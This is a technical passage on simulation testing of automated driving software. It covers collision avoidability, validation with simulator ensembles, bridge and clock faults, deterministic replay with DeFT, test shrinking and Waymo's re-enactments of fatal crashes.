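At 10 m/s, *d* is 9.2 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, and a delay of 0.3 seconds would add 3 metres. It also works better for a stopped car than an oncoming one. If the Chevrolet is 15 metres away, the formula gives the Volkswagen enough space to stop, but the Chevrolet will still hit it.

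The share of avoidable collisions also depends on the driving software. With the same set-up, the developers labelled 40 per cent of collisions avoidable when CARLA's built-in traffic software drove the ego vehicle, and 84 per cent when a neural network did.

Regulators compare the software with a human driver. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. It forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would avoid it in the same scenario. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the regulation offers two driver models, one of them based on reaction time. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the result of the assessment depends on the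 choice of driver model, the test criteria and the parameters used to describe the scenario.

Whether a failure counts as the software's fault also depends on where the scenario starts. In the earlier wet-road example, the software starts braking after 0.3 seconds and the tyres limit braking to 4 m/s², so it needs 15.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A reference driver with the same tyres who takes one second to react needs 22.5 metres, and so crashes in every variant in which the software crashes. Under this test, none of these failures would count as faults of the software. But an attentive driver would probably have slowed down on the wet road before the stopped car came into view. A reference driver who takes over when the scenario begins starts at the software's speed, so a fair comparison should let the reference driver handle the approach as well.

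A more lenient standard requires only that some escape existed. To select crash scenarios for training a neural network, *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) tried a fixed list of trajectories in each one and discarded any scenario in which every trajectory ended in a collision. A scenario can pass this check even if the only escape is a manoeuvre that no driver would have had a reason to start in time.

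Li, Sifakis and colleagues calculate whether a safe choice existed for situations in which the ego vehicle must give way, such as merging from a side road. They use three functions:

- *B*(*v*) is the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop from speed *v*.
- *TA*(*x*, *v*) is the time it needs to cover distance *x* while accelerating from speed *v*.
- *VA*(*x*, *v*) is its speed at the end of that distance.

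Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the merging point at 10 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s² and can accelerate at 2 m/s². It can stop in 8.3 metres, so waiting is safe. If it goes ahead, it reaches the merging point after 1.7 seconds at 13.4 m/s, and then needs 15 metres to stop. With a speed limit of 15 m/s on the main road, going ahead is safe only if the approaching car is at least 26 metres from the merging point and the car ahead is at least 15 metres beyond it. If the approaching car is closer than that and the ego vehicle goes ahead, a resulting collision is the software's fault.

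If the ego vehicle starts only 5 metres from the merging point, it cannot stop in time. If the approaching car is also less than about 7 metres away, the ego vehicle cannot get through first either, so the collision is unavoidable.

The three functions can come from the software's developers or from experiments on the software. Experiments can hide control-level failures, because a controller that brakes too gently produces a large *B*(*v*), which makes its own collisions look unavoidable. *B*(*v*) may also have more than one value at a given speed. Autoware needed 22.1 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 m/s than when it passed through 27.5 m/s while already braking from 30 m/s. Testers should therefore calculate avoidability from what the tyres and brakes can do, not from how the software usually uses them.

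### Variants that no longer resemble the crash or normal traffic

Some defaults in Safa and colleagues' pipeline can change the type of crash. If a report does not make clear which way the other car was travelling, the converter makes it oncoming, because that is the riskiest arrangement. A rear-end crash with a vague report could therefore become a head-on crash in all 2,000 variants. Human raters can catch an error like this, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong speed.

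A stricter check is to keep only the variants that still reproduce the recorded crash within the tolerances Salsabil and Elbaum use for reconstructions.

Resemblance to normal traffic is a separate matter. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, measure it with a model trained on recordings of real vehicles on highways and at intersections. For each logical scenario, the model learns which combinations of parameters are common and gives every new variant a likelihood. Their search then maximises

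*G* = (*A*^(*ω*²) + *N*^((1−*ω*)²))^(e^(*ω*(1−*ω*)))

where *A* measures how dangerous the variant is, *N* measures how natural it is, and the tester sets *ω* between 0 and 1. At *ω* = 0 the formula reduces to 1 + *N*, so the search looks only for natural variants. At *ω* = 1 it reduces to *A* + 1, and only danger counts.

Yan and colleagues illustrate the difference on a two-lane highway. In the most dangerous variant, a car in the ego vehicle's blind spot swerves into it. No driver could react in time, so the crash doesn't reveal a weakness in the software. In a medium-risk variant, a car creeps partly over the lane line and stops. InterFuser, a neural network that drives from sensor data, misjudged how far the car stuck out and hit it, which did reveal a weakness.

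The mix of variants can reverse the ranking of two driving systems. Across all risk levels, Apollo scored 85.06 for safety and a simple rule-based driver scored 61.65. With natural variants alone, Apollo scored 84.35 and the simple driver scored 86.21.

However, a likelihood learned from recordings of ordinary traffic is a poor way to judge crash variants. Drivers who fall asleep and cross the centre line are rare in those recordings, so a faithful copy of the Chevrolet crash would probably get a very low score. An unlikely variant can also expose a real defect, so low naturalness is a good reason to investigate a failure later, but not to delete it.

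### Errors in the simulator

A simulator or its monitoring code can report a collision that did not happen. *Txt2Sce* infers a collision when jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds 300 m/s³, measured over 5 to 15 milliseconds. If a simulated car goes from no braking to braking at 6 m/s² within 10 milliseconds, the jerk is 600 m/s³, and the monitor records a collision although the car has touched nothing. Some of the study's 179 collisions may be false alarms of this kind, especially since jerky driving was by far the most common problem it found.

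A simulator can also miss collisions, and *ICSFuzz* (2024) presents a tool that searches for those that CARLA's own detector fails to report. A tester can catch both errors by using the vehicles' recorded positions, headings and sizes to calculate whether their outlines ever overlapped.

Errors in the simulated physics are harder to spot because the same physics produces the recorded positions. One way to look for them is to run the same scenario in a different simulator.

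### What to do when simulators disagree

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping program in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The researchers call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators, because they assume such a failure comes from the driving software.

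Their tool, MultiSim, uses agreement between simulators to guide the search. It runs every road in two simulators and calculates the road's fitness in each. The search favours roads where the car does badly in both and the two values are close. It also replaces some of the weaker roads with random new ones to keep the population varied. An older method, digital siblings, runs an independent search in each simulator and merges the results afterwards.

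On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for digital siblings and 47 per cent for searches in a single simulator. More than half of the failures found in a single simulator therefore did not recur in the others. The experiments tested lane-keeping networks on roads without other traffic, so the percentages could be quite different for a full ADS in a crash scenario.

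*SimFusion* uses a detailed simulator as the reference and a fast, simplified one to save time. Its developers ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two simulators would give the same verdict. During the search, a scenario runs in the fast simulator if the classifier's predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. The developers then rerun every failure from the fast simulator in the detailed one.

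The study tested Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich. The simulators agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were scenarios that passed in both. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7 per cent failed in both for Autoware Mini, and about 4 per cent for FrenetiX. These shares are calculated from the study's precision and recall figures, which appear to be listed under the wrong system names, since each set matches the other system's agreement rate. An agreement rate of nearly 80 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a particular failure is real.

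The table gives the average number of failures per search that also occurred in the detailed simulator. All methods had the same amount of time in each test. The "prediction" method trains a model to estimate a scenario's fitness and skips the simulation when the estimate is clear enough.

| Test | Time | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Prediction | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
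| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| FrenetiX, lane change in traffic | 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Averaged over the three tests, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the prediction method. It also needed 31 per cent fewer detailed runs than the search that used only the detailed simulator.

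The classifier accounts for only part of SimFusion's advantage. Compared with choosing the simulator at random, the advantage shrank to 17 per cent for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that implies about 36 failures with random choice, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone, so most of the gain there came from adding a fast simulator to the search. The method also misses some failures. The developers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and had never reached the detailed one, and 20 per cent failed in the pedestrian test and 16 per cent with FrenetiX.

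SimFusion counts a failure as confirmed if it happens in CARLA or BeamNG, the two detailed simulators. This check rules out failures caused by errors in the fast simulator, but not those caused by errors in the detailed ones. It also does not show that the driving software could have avoided the failure. In the pedestrian test, for example, a run fails if the moving car comes within one metre of the pedestrian, even if the car had no time to stop.

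MultiSim's stricter rule, which requires the simulators to agree, can discard control-level failures that matter. The fast simulator for Autoware Mini uses a simplified vehicle model, and such models typically leave out tyre slip. A wheel-slip failure would therefore appear only in the detailed simulator, and the rule would reject it. For failures that depend on grip, the tester should compare two simulators that both model tyres in detail. Both also need the same definition of a failure. Yang, Zhou and Chen, in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that one tool declares a car stuck after 20 seconds, another after 30 and a third after 60, so a car that stands still for 25 seconds fails under one rule and passes under the other two.

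### Faults in the link between simulator and software

Autoware commands a tyre angle, speed and acceleration, whereas CARLA expects positions for the accelerator, brake and steering wheel. *CARLA-Autoware-Bridge* (Kaljavesi, Kerbl and colleagues, 2024) describes a bridge that translates between them, using its own PID controller for the pedals and a conversion from tyre angle to steering-wheel angle. A fault in either can look like a control failure in Autoware.

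Kaljavesi and colleagues showed that the bridge between Autoware and the simulator can cause failures by testing it with and without their corrections. In the first test, Autoware was supposed to hold 8.33 m/s on a straight road. The car never reached that speed with the pedal controller's default settings. It did with tuned settings, although its speed still varied in places. In the second test, the car stayed in its lane through three sharp turns when the bridge used the steering conversion, but without the conversion it left the lane at the first turn and Autoware disengaged. Autoware was the same in both runs, so a tester who saw only the run without the conversion could easily have blamed Autoware's controller.

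Wrong vehicle dimensions can cause a similar error. The bridge comes with parameters for one vehicle, a Volkswagen T2 van, and Safa and colleagues used Autoware with a T2 model in one of their set-ups. But their scenario template has the software drive a Lincoln MKZ saloon by default, and they do not explain how the two settings relate. If any run simulated the Lincoln while Autoware was using the van's dimensions, Autoware would have calculated its steering for the wrong distance between the axles.

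Clocks can also disagree. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases*, describe the problem with the ratio

*r* = *T*(simulated) / *T*(real)

If a computer needs two seconds to simulate one second of driving, *r* is 0.5. A module in the driving software that uses the computer's clock would then measure an oncoming car moving 10 metres in two seconds, and estimate its speed as 5 m/s when the simulated speed is 10 m/s. Slow simulation can also hide delays in the software. A detector that needs 100 milliseconds to process an image uses only 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so the ego vehicle reacts sooner than it would on a road.

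Li, He and colleagues place a program between the simulator and the driving software to keep their clocks in step. It controls the time that the software reads and holds back each command until the simulated clock has caught up. Without such a program, a tester can check for a clock fault by rerunning the failing variant with fewer sensors or on a faster computer. If the failure disappears when the simulation keeps up with real time, it probably came from the clocks or from the reaction delay that they distort.

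### Are tests with critical scenarios valid at all?

Li, Sifakis and colleagues make the objection more general. They argue that a valid test must avoid both false rejection, which means failing software for a situation it could not have handled, and false acceptance, which means passing software that succeeded by luck.

Most critical-scenario methods probably count unavoidable collisions as faults of the driving software, because they reward danger without checking whether a safe response still exists. A search that minimises time to collision can continue past the point where the collision becomes unavoidable. Testers also usually choose the parameter ranges by hand, without comparing them with what the vehicle can do.

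Their example of the second error is two cars approaching a merging point at the same speed. If the danger zone extends 5 metres on either side of the point, the cars can collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. In every other case, a car that ignores all other traffic passes the test.

They conclude that tests should stay within nominal conditions, where other road users obey the traffic rules and the vehicle has no defects and carries out its software's commands faithfully. They also want every test to require a reaction from the ego vehicle.

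Supporters of critical-scenario testing could answer that a vehicle may be able to avoid an accident it did not cause. The Chevrolet's driver caused the crash by falling asleep, but a good driver in the other car might still have escaped in some variants. The table of accidents attributed to other vehicles therefore does not show how many of those accidents the ego vehicle could have avoided. Real drivers do fall asleep, and a standard limited to nominal conditions would exclude the Chevrolet crash.

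They could add that they aim to find defects, not to measure how safe a vehicle is. A false alarm then takes only the time to investigate it, and an avoidability check can remove many false alarms automatically. This answer works for a tool that gives developers a list of failures to examine, but not for a study that presents the raw number of failures as a result. Safa and colleagues report no avoidability check.

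The experiments by Li, Sifakis and colleagues also support part of the other side's case, because they show that valid tests can produce many failures. They tested eight driving systems, four modular and four neural networks, in situations where they could work out which choices were safe. All eight systems failed, most often in cases close to the point where going ahead becomes safe. All four neural networks also failed some cases after passing harder ones, in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of tests in the affected situations.

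Nominal conditions are particularly unsuitable for control-level failures. A tester who assumes that the vehicle carries out its commands faithfully rules out delayed brakes and worn actuators, which a controller has to cope with on a real road.

### Tracing an unexpected control failure

Suppose a variant of the Chevrolet crash, with Autoware driving the Volkswagen, ends in an unexpected collision. The planner commanded braking at 6 m/s² and a move to the right-hand edge of the road, but the car stayed too far left.

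To check whether the crash was avoidable, the tester reruns the variant with the Volkswagen moving exactly along the planned path. If the cars still collide, the plan was bad or the crash was unavoidable, and the controller is not the main cause. If they miss each other, the tester must also confirm that the tyres had enough grip to follow the path, since a simulator can move a car along a path that no real car could follow.

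Whether the Chevrolet moves realistically matters less here than it does for a planning failure, because the controller follows a path and does not react to the Chevrolet itself. If the Volkswagen leaves a path it could have followed, the controller is at fault even if the Chevrolet moved oddly. The speed, road friction and vehicle load must still be plausible.

To rule out a simulator error, the tester repeats the variant several times, then gives the same path to the same controller in another simulator with detailed tyres. To check the link, the tester compares what the planner asked for, what the controller commanded and what the vehicle did:

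| Planned braking | Commanded | Achieved | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | Controller |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s², tyres below their limit | Bridge or simulated brakes |
| 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s², tyres at their limit | Planner, which asked for more than the road allows |
| 6 m/s², but the path arrives half a second late | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | Planner or message passing |

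Only the pattern in the top row suggests a fault in the controller, and even then the tester has to check the controller's inputs. A controller that receives a wrong speed or position can give the wrong command without being defective.

The next step is to replace the controller and leave everything else unchanged, including the path, the bridge and the timing. If the collision disappears with the substitute and returns with the original, over enough runs to rule out chance, the original controller is very probably responsible.

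Tracing a failure to its cause in the code would show whether the driving software is at fault. In the wheel-slip failure from *Txt2Sce*, for example, the controller did not check whether its commands were feasible on a slippery road. That is a defect even though the simulated wheels may slip at the wrong point, since the friction values were drawn at random and CARLA's tyre model is only approximate.

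## What is deterministic replay still needed for?

Varying a scenario finds failures, but developers need to see a failure again to repair it, and it may not recur when they rerun the scenario. Deterministic replay reproduces it on demand. Developers also use replay to check that a repair works, to compare two versions of the software on the same inputs, and to test whether the software would have avoided a particular crash.

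### Crashes that do not come back

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, measured how often Apollo repeats a crash. They collected 6,158 scenarios from eight tools that generate dangerous traffic situations, including AV-FUZZER, and Apollo collided in 658 of them. They then reran each scenario nine times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the 658 collisions, and only 471 (71.58 per cent) recurred in every rerun.

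The other 187 collisions were therefore flaky. Between 60 and 94 of them did not recur in each round, so a flaky collision had a 50 to 68 per cent chance of recurring in any one rerun. The count includes only scenarios that crashed the first time, so it doesn't show how many of the other 5,500 would have crashed on a later run.

In one of the flaky scenarios, Apollo drives around a parked vehicle and approaches a car waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it planned to pull up beside that car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, cut across the car's path and hit it. At that rate, a developer would need five runs on average to see the collision again, and would have about a one-in-nine chance of not seeing it in ten runs.

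### Rebuilding the planner's inputs

Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, reproduces faulty paths without rerunning the whole system. It relies on the planning modules of Apollo and Autoware always returning the same path for the same input, which the developers of both systems confirmed. Reruns differ because the planner receives different messages, or the same messages at different times. A tester who knows exactly which messages led to a faulty path can therefore reproduce that path at will.

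Apollo's planner works from a snapshot of the route, the ego vehicle's position, the traffic lights and the predicted movements of other road users. A recording of the messages between modules contains all of this information, but it doesn't show which messages were in the snapshot for a given path. DeFT works out which messages were in each snapshot.

Suppose a prediction message triggers the planner at 0 milliseconds, and the planner publishes a path at 220 milliseconds, close to the average in the experiments. The planner must have taken its snapshot between those two times. DeFT picks a random moment in that interval and discards every message published after it. From the remaining position messages, it usually picks the newest, with a small probability of picking an older one because the newest may not have arrived yet. It never picks a message older than the one it chose for the previous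 path. The planner carries some information from one path to the next, so DeFT then runs it on all the rebuilt snapshots in order and compares each new path with the recorded one.

The comparison uses the distance

*E* = √(∑ ((*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*′ᵢ)²))

where (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is a point on the recorded path and (*x*′ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ) the matching point on the new one. If a path has 100 points and each is 70 centimetres off, *E* is 7 metres. DeFT reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 paths with a distance of exactly zero, or 97 per cent. Rerunning the scenarios reproduced about 1,100 paths exactly, or 0.5 per cent. With a tolerance of about 7 metres, the shares were 99 and 72 per cent.

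Huai and colleagues tried the more obvious solution of making the planner save its own inputs, but this added 50 milliseconds to each 220-millisecond planning step, a delay that could itself change how the vehicle drives. DeFT takes about the same time per path, but does its work after the run.

Given the rebuilt inputs, the planner produced the faulty path again every time for all 658 collisions. A deterministic program must repeat itself on the same input, so the more important finding is that ordinary recordings contain enough information to rebuild that input.

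Huai and colleagues also measured how long it took to see each failure again. The last column of the table adds DeFT's average time for rebuilding the inputs, which their own figures appear to leave out:

| Scenario generator | Collisions | Rerunning the scenario | Replaying the planner's inputs | Time saved | Time saved, including rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BehAVExplor | 214 | 152 s | 79 s | 48% | 19% |
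| DriveFuzz | 115 | 132 s | 72 s | 46% | 29% |
| AV-FUZZER | 99 | 105 s | 57 s | 46% | 26% |
| SAMOTA | 93 | 94 s | 53 s | 44% | – |
| DeepCollision | 56 | 123 s | 58 s | 53% | 42% |
| DoppelTest | 43 | 60 s | 15 s | 74% | 53% |
| scenoRITA | 27 | 57 s | 21 s | 64% | 38% |
| Decictor | 11 | 334 s | 75 s | 78% | 71% |

The reported time savings range from 43.69 to 77.64 per cent, but the highest figure is based on only 11 collisions. Rebuilding reduces the savings considerably the first time, though a developer rebuilds only once per failure and may replay the result dozens of times. DeFT has little speed advantage if a failure recurs on every run. Compared with a single run of the scenario, it took 6 to 13 per cent less time for six generators and 5 per cent more for scenoRITA.

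### What a reproduced plan leaves out

DeFT tests planning but not control. It searches for a planned path that leads to the collision, and its test fails if the planner produces that path again. In a control-level failure, the planned path was acceptable, so DeFT has nothing to reproduce. Replaying messages to the control module would not solve this, as the wet-road example showed.

DeFT also infers the collision instead of simulating it. This is reasonable while the planner is unchanged, but it makes the test a weaker check on a repair. Once a developer changes the planner, the test passes if the new path is different enough from the faulty one, even if the new path leads into a different car. The developer therefore still has to do closed-loop runs after the test passes.

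Huai and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Autoware 0.45.0 and its official test scenarios. In each rerun without DeFT, half of the paths differed from the original by less than 0.9 metres, but the largest difference was over 1,500 metres. DeFT reproduced at least three-quarters of the paths exactly, and its largest difference was 10.4 metres. The experiment shows that DeFT also works with a second driving system, but it didn't involve reproducing collisions, and many of the scenarios were simple drives along a straight road.

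Other tools use recordings to find causes outside planning. *ACAV* (2024) presents a method that searches Apollo's accident recordings for the events that led to each accident. The method identified wrong predictions, bad speed plans and vehicles going out of control, and because it found the last of these, it may be useful for control-level failures. Using it with Autoware would take extra engineering because Autoware's messages lack some of the fields it uses.

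*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a method that traces a violation to a module by replacing recorded messages. It checks the planner's output first, then the other modules if the planner isn't at fault. Two runs rarely contain identical messages, so the method treats messages as equivalent if the vehicle was in nearly the same state. With a 20-centimetre grid, for example, a path planned at position (3 m, 1 m) in one run can stand in for a path planned at (3.1 m, 1.05 m) in another.

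### Comparing versions on equal terms

Flaky scenarios make it hard to tell whether a new version of the software is better. Suppose the old version crashes in 20 per cent of runs of a scenario and the new one in 10 per cent. If a tester runs each version ten times, there is a 38 per cent chance that the new version will crash at least as often as the old one, and the tester could then reject a change that halved the crash rate.

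When two versions of the code run on identical inputs, a difference in output can come only from the code change. Huai and colleagues point out that their planner tests keep giving the same output until someone changes the planner, so developers can see exactly which tests a change affects. The tests also suit mutation testing, in which developers insert small faults to check whether their tests detect them. If results varied between runs of the same code, a tester couldn't tell whether an inserted fault had caused a different result.

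Planner tests do not cover the rest of the software, so to compare whole versions, developers need the entire system to run repeatably. Sagmeister and colleagues built their fixed-order method for these comparisons, for debugging, and for the automatic tests that developers run after every change. All modules run in one thread, so pausing one in the middle of a calculation stops the whole system. But because the modules also share one process, the method can't test how the system copes when a single module crashes.

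Running everything in sequence is slow for large systems. Huang and colleagues fix in advance when each module reads and writes, which also lets their simulator determine which calculations can safely run at the same time. With four processor cores, it ran a benchmark modelled on Autoware about 3.7 times as fast as a sequential simulator, without losing repeatability. The fixed schedule adds delay, since a module that finishes early still has to wait for its scheduled time to publish.

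Neither group connected a complete driving system to the CARLA simulator, which adds its own variation. *Pylot* (2021) describes a modular driving system designed for deterministic replay in CARLA. Pylot's modules wait for a marker message before starting each calculation. Amini and colleagues still found flaky tests with Pylot, so repeatable driving software may not be enough if the simulator varies.

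### Shrinking a failing test

A failing scenario may last a minute and include a dozen vehicles, most of which have nothing to do with the failure. Developers can shorten it with delta debugging, which removes part of a test, checks whether the failure still occurs, and keeps the shorter version if it does.

Valle and colleagues illustrate this with a small robot that follows a track of 20 waypoints and leaves it at the 17th. The algorithm first removes the waypoints after the 17th. It then starts the robot at waypoint 9, and the robot still leaves the track. The same happens from waypoint 13, but not from waypoint 15. The algorithm therefore adds a waypoint back and ends with a test that starts at waypoint 14.

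This fails if outcomes vary, because a single pass doesn't prove that the removed part mattered. Valle and colleagues therefore run each candidate 30 times. They first run the original test repeatedly and sort its failures into groups, such as leaving the track at one bend or at another, and choose the largest group as the target. A shorter test must then meet two conditions:

- It has to reproduce the target failure often enough. The odds of the failure in the original test, divided by the odds in the shorter one, must be at most 1.68.
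- The failures have to look alike. A statistical test must find no significant difference between them, for example in where the robot left the track.

If the original test fails in 20 of 30 runs, its odds of failure are 20 to 10, or 2. A shorter test that fails in 17 of 30 runs has odds of 1.31, and the ratio between the two odds, 1.53, is acceptable. If the shorter test fails in only 16 runs, the ratio rises to 1.75 and the algorithm rejects it. The second condition is weaker than it sounds, because a statistical test based on few failures often misses a real difference.

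Thirty runs per candidate take a long time, so a faster version runs each candidate once and continues if the failure looks typical. It does the 30 runs only when a candidate passes or the search is about to end, and returns to an earlier candidate if the check fails. On three tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, a refined form of this version cut the time to reach the failure by 60 to 84 per cent on average. The shortened tests reproduced the failure in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Each reduction still took between three and seven hours. Using ten runs per check was faster, but on one track the shortened tests reproduced the failure in only 56 per cent of runs.

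Valle and colleagues did not test road vehicles, for which shortening a test is riskier. A car that starts a test mid-manoeuvre lacks the earlier driving history, which in Apollo changes the stopping distance, so a shortened test could produce a similar collision for a different reason. Shortened tests also tend to fail more often than the originals, so a tester has to estimate the failure probability before shortening the test.

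### Would the software have avoided this crash?

The best-known replays of real crashes come from Waymo, a driverless taxi company. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, 72 of which had a usable map and a suitable vehicle. An outside firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then put Waymo's software in place of each driver in turn, which gave 91 re-enactments.

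The researchers could not replace the human driver with the software a few seconds before impact. If the driver had been speeding, the software would arrive later and the vehicles would miss each other. They therefore shifted the software's timing so that it would collide with the other vehicle if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let it drive. The other vehicle kept to its course whatever the software did.

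| Role of the software | Re-enactments | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The first row is weak evidence of driving skill. Many of these crashes began when a driver drifted off the road or ran a red light, and software that keeps its lane and obeys signals avoids them. In the Chevrolet crash, any system that does not fall asleep would pass in the Chevrolet's role.

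The second row is more informative. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. In the four less severe cases, a vehicle turned left across the software's path, and in one of them the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph (82 to 47 km/h). Two re-enactments resemble the Volkswagen's side of the Chevrolet crash, with an oncoming vehicle moving into the software's lane. The software avoided one collision by braking so that the vehicle passed in front, and the other by moving to the right within its lane. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) gives the result as 100 per cent "avoided or mitigated" apart from the rear-end cases, a figure that includes the four less severe collisions.

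Each re-enactment used one reconstruction and produced one outcome. The researchers varied only the timing of some traffic lights, in half-second steps, and reported the worst result for those cases. A pass therefore doesn't show how close the software came to failing, or whether it would pass again if the other car had been 1 m/s faster. The simulation also assumed average sensor performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic, so the software could not swerve into a third car. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that crashes caused by humans reveal little about the crashes the software might cause itself.

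*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger, using the 16 re-enactments that required hard braking or steering. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and the model prevented 10. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence of how the two would compare in general, although the software also had the lower risk of serious injury in all 16. The model started from the software's approach speed, so the comparison measures only emergency reactions.

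Waymo has also used replay on its own near misses. When a safety driver took over from the software, engineers simulated what would have happened without the intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 29 such simulated contacts alongside 18 real ones. Because the software's own driving led to these situations, replaying them can reveal problems that replays of human drivers' crashes do not.

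Researchers outside the company that develops a driving system usually lack the software needed to reproduce its failures exactly. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) replays a video of a real crash in which an automated car met an oncoming pickup on a rural road, then steered across the centre line, left the road and rolled over. The researchers didn't have access to the car's planner, so they substituted a simple one that steers towards the lane centre it perceives. The substitute also left the road, and it made the same decisions in every replay. But these results don't show why the original planner failed.

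*DeepCrashTest* (2020) shows how variations can add to such a replay. It rebuilt a crash from dashcam video and gave the car a simple automatic braking system. At about 90 km/h, the system braked but the car still hit the obstacle. Eight of 128 simulated variations avoided the collision, although the replay alone could have suggested that it was unavoidable.

Newer work mostly improves the scenarios instead of testing driving software in them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a generator trained to match how real drivers react and brake before a crash. A tester could use it to replace the unresponsive other driver in Waymo's tests with a more realistic one. The published results measure how realistic the scenarios are, but don't include tests of driving software.

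### From a variant to a repair and back

A tester can use variation and replay in turn. In the wet-road example, the software might normally start braking after 0.3 seconds but need 0.6 seconds in one run out of ten.

The tester runs many variants with speeds of 8 to 12 m/s and gaps of 15 to 20 metres. One of the collisions happens at 10 m/s with a 17.5-metre gap, where the car normally stops two metres short.

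Fifty reruns of that variant produce five collisions, which gives an estimated failure probability of 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 per cent. The tester now knows that the failure is real but intermittent, and roughly how many collision-free runs it will take to check a repair.

Recording has to start with the first variant, because a rare collision may take hundreds of runs to recur. For a control-level failure, the tester needs exact times for the planned path, the commands and the vehicle's response. Huai and colleagues note that the planner's input messages are small enough to record without slowing the software, whereas recording raw sensor data can cause delays.

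When the tester feeds the recorded inputs to the planner, the planner again plans to stop in time, so it is not producing a bad path. The recorded times show that the braking command came 0.3 seconds late. The tester can then run the whole system in a fixed order with that delay added, and the car crashes every time. The developer finds and removes the cause, then reruns the same test. To confirm the repair under normal timing, the tester reruns the original variant. If that variant failed in 10 per cent of runs before the repair, an unrepaired system would pass 29 runs in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. If the true failure rate was only 3.3 per cent, the bottom of the interval, it takes about 90 clean runs to reach the same 5 per cent threshold.

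After the repair, the tester varies the speed and gap again. The software now always starts braking after 0.3 seconds, and the variant at 10 m/s passes every time. Across the full ranges of speed and gap, however, the share of runs that end in a collision falls only from about 36 to 33 per cent. The late command caused the failure that the tester happened to pick, but most of the other collisions occur because the car approaches too fast for a wet road. If the tester had only replayed the original failure, the repair would have looked completely successful. The tester keeps that replay as a regression test for later versions and investigates one of the remaining collisions next.
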